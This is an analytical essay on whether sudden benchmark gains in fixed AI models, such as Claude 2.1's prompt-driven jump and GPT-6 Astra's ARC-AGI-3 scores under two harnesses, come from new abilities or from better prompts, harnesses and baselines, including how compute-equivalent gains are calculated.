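A sudden gain in a fixed model cannot come from learning new attention patterns, because its weights do not change. The best-known example involves Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023 with a 200,000-token context window, or about 500 pages. Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long document of Paul Graham's startup essays, then asked the model for the most fun thing to do in the city. Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

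Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, from December 2023, reports that starting the model's reply with one sentence, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", raised the score from 27% to 98%.

The model could evidently find the hidden sentence before the change. In a similar test, Anthropic inserted a line about a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US spending bill. Claude picked up the reference but tended not to treat the holiday as real. Anthropic attributes this to training that discouraged claims a document does not support, which also made the model less likely to rely on sentences that looked out of place. As a control, Anthropic asked about a sentence that did belong in one of the essays, and reports that the model answered correctly wherever that essay stood in the document. But later in the same post, Anthropic describes 90% to 95% accuracy on this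 question with the new prompt as an improvement, which would be impossible if the model had already answered correctly at every position.

Most or all of the 71-point gain probably came from an ability the model already had. The model received no tool, and any baseline that also asked for the relevant sentence first would presumably have scored about the same. But the new opening also hints that a relevant sentence exists. Every document in the test contained one, so the test didn't penalize a model for always quoting something. On a document without an answer, the same opening might produce an irrelevant quotation or a false claim, which the original training was meant to prevent. A fairer test would include such documents and count "no answer" as correct for them. The 98% score measures how well the model can find a sentence, but we can't tell from it whether the prompt makes the model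 more reliable overall.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation behind the test, ARC Prize, reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests on its Semi-Private set of games.

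OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn and gradually lost access to its earlier moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

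ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the two features that OpenAI recommends. ARC Prize repeated the test at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
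| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The adapter cost less in every row, so greater spending does not explain the difference. On the games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. In the bottom row, reasoning was set to none, so there should have been no reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added more than 61 points. Either that setting leaves some reasoning on, or much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the record of earlier moves. ARC Prize ran retained reasoning and this record handling together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

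Whether the adapter recovered points or added them depends on what counts as the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. The adapter restored what the Standard harness had removed if the comparison is with those products, but it is extra software for managing memory if the comparison is with a bare model. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games using only its own notes, and it will publish both scores. Neither view implies that Astra learned anything between the two runs.

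The harness matters more when the models being compared were run on different ones. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. With that harness for both, the gap is 54.9 points, or 40% smaller. Comparing both models with the adapter would be just as fair. OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9, and the same factor on the Semi-Private games would give about 22%. The gap would then be about 77 points, or 16% smaller than the headline gap. That estimate assumes that the two sets of games respond alike. By either calculation, most of the gap comes from the new model.

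### What a better prompt is worth in computation

Some researchers count gains on fixed models as a driver of progress in their own right. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements that developers or users can make after the main training, such as prompting methods, tools and light fine-tuning. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

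1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation $C$, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training computation and the improvement.
3. Estimate the training computation $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

If a small model with a new prompt matches a model that used five times as much training computation, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers and were not highly confident in any single figure.

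Leopold Aschenbrenner made a larger claim in his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, arguing that simple obstacles keep models from using abilities they already have. He calls removing these obstacles "unhobbling", and his examples include chain-of-thought prompting, tools and the software that runs agents. He counts unhobbling as a source of AI progress alongside larger computers and better algorithms, and expects it to turn chatbots into something close to a remote worker.

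Such conversions exaggerate the effect of a weak baseline. Suppose that accuracy rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A gain of $\Delta$ points then has a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{\Delta/b}$. If a matched baseline recovers a share $r$ of the gain at every model size, only $(1-r)\Delta$ points remain, and

$$\text{matched compute-equivalent gain} = (\text{reported compute-equivalent gain})^{\,1-r}.$$

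The hypothetical method from the start raised a score from 50% to 65%, but a better baseline recovered 12 of those 15 points. If ten times the training computation adds 10 points, the reported gain is equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32. The remaining 3 points are equivalent to a factor of $10^{0.3}$, or about 2. A reader who sees "equivalent to 32 times the training computation" would greatly overestimate the method's effect.

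A weak baseline may inflate the review's figure for the gain from solved examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the 175-billion model did without them. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of sizes gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26. This figure depends on how good the large model's zero-shot prompt was. The small model needed only one example to beat the large one, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the task and its format clear. Reynolds and McDonell showed for translation that rewording a zero-shot prompt could provide much of the same benefit. If a better prompt recovered half of the improvement in SuperGLUE score at every model size, a compute-equivalent gain of 26 would shrink to about 5. On two other tests,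 the review puts the gain from examples at only about 2.

The problem is worse when the baseline is flat. If a format keeps every available model near chance, no increase in compute within the range of the data is enough to match the improved model, so the data can't put an upper limit on the gain. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, practice questions lowered the point of emergence by a factor of 23, which looks like a compute-equivalent gain of 23 from a little training on how to answer with letters.

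Chain-of-thought prompting has a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on GSM8K, because writing out steps improved PaLM 62B more than scaling it to 540B would have. That is a fair estimate of the gain from writing steps compared with answering at once, but it does not apply to prompts for a model that writes steps by default. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains on more recent models.

People who think sudden gains are smooth progress measured badly can apply the same correction to progress between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each amount of training computation, with one curve for models from before November 2023 and another for later models. The area between the curves shrank about sixfold once every model had the same practice. This comparison is at equal computation, so the gains developers have made by using far more computation remain.

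### Why a recovered ability still matters

The best reply to all this is that a poor prompt keeps people from using an ability as well as from measuring it. In the Claude 2.1 test, someone who relied on the original prompt got the right answer about a quarter of the time. Fixing the prompt gave that person a sudden, large improvement, and few users care that the model itself had learned nothing new.

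Large prompting gains matter even more to safety testers. If a test finds that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 27% of the time, but one added sentence would raise that to 98%, the developer may release the model because of the lower figure. Prompts and harnesses are cheap, so many people can look for such a sentence after release. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of measured ability than the one considered dangerous. The size of the buffer should reflect the gap between what the tester measured and what someone else might achieve, so it should be based on the tester's actual baseline, even if that baseline was weak. A better baseline still helps because it reduces the buffer needed.

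According to OpenAI, people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and Codex already had retained reasoning and compaction in July 2026, so nothing changed for them when the model's ARC-AGI-3 score tripled. The jump was real for developers whose setups had lacked these features and for anyone who had judged the model by its leaderboard score.

### What each view predicts for future models

If most sudden gains are smooth progress measured badly, light training or a better prompt format should reveal a steady trend in small models before their standard scores move. That trend should help predict what larger models will do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tests this kind of forecasting on OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It fine-tunes models that still score near chance on MMLU or GSM8K and uses the results to predict when larger ones will succeed from a few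 examples in the prompt. If sudden gains are mostly measurement problems, rewording prompts should also help less and less on the newest models, because developers already train on the usual question formats. The small effects of prompts on recent reasoning models fit this expectation, as do the reinforcement-learning retests, in which better prompts for the untrained models removed much of the reported gain.

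Aschenbrenner's view predicts that fixed models will keep gaining as people build better tools and harnesses. The Next Web provides some support for this too, reporting that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A stricter test would freeze one model, run it each year in the best available harness with the same token budget, and tune the original harness with equal care. Gains that lasted under those conditions would be evidence for unhobbling. But each repair can happen only once. After a feature such as retained reasoning becomes the default, the next model starts with it, so projecting the earlier gain forward would count it twice.

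If important abilities depend on attention patterns that form abruptly, even careful tests of smaller models will sometimes fail to predict them. Two training runs with the same data and model size could differ on a particular skill, and light fine-tuning might not reveal the skill until the pattern has nearly formed. Checking this for large models would require repeating very expensive training runs, so the evidence is likely to remain limited.

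Over the next few generations, large gains on fixed models will probably come from harnesses that manage memory and tools, and rarely from prompt wording. Changing the harness changed Astra's score by at least 35 points at every reasoning setting, while Ku's detailed instructions made no significant difference to reasoning models' overall accuracy.
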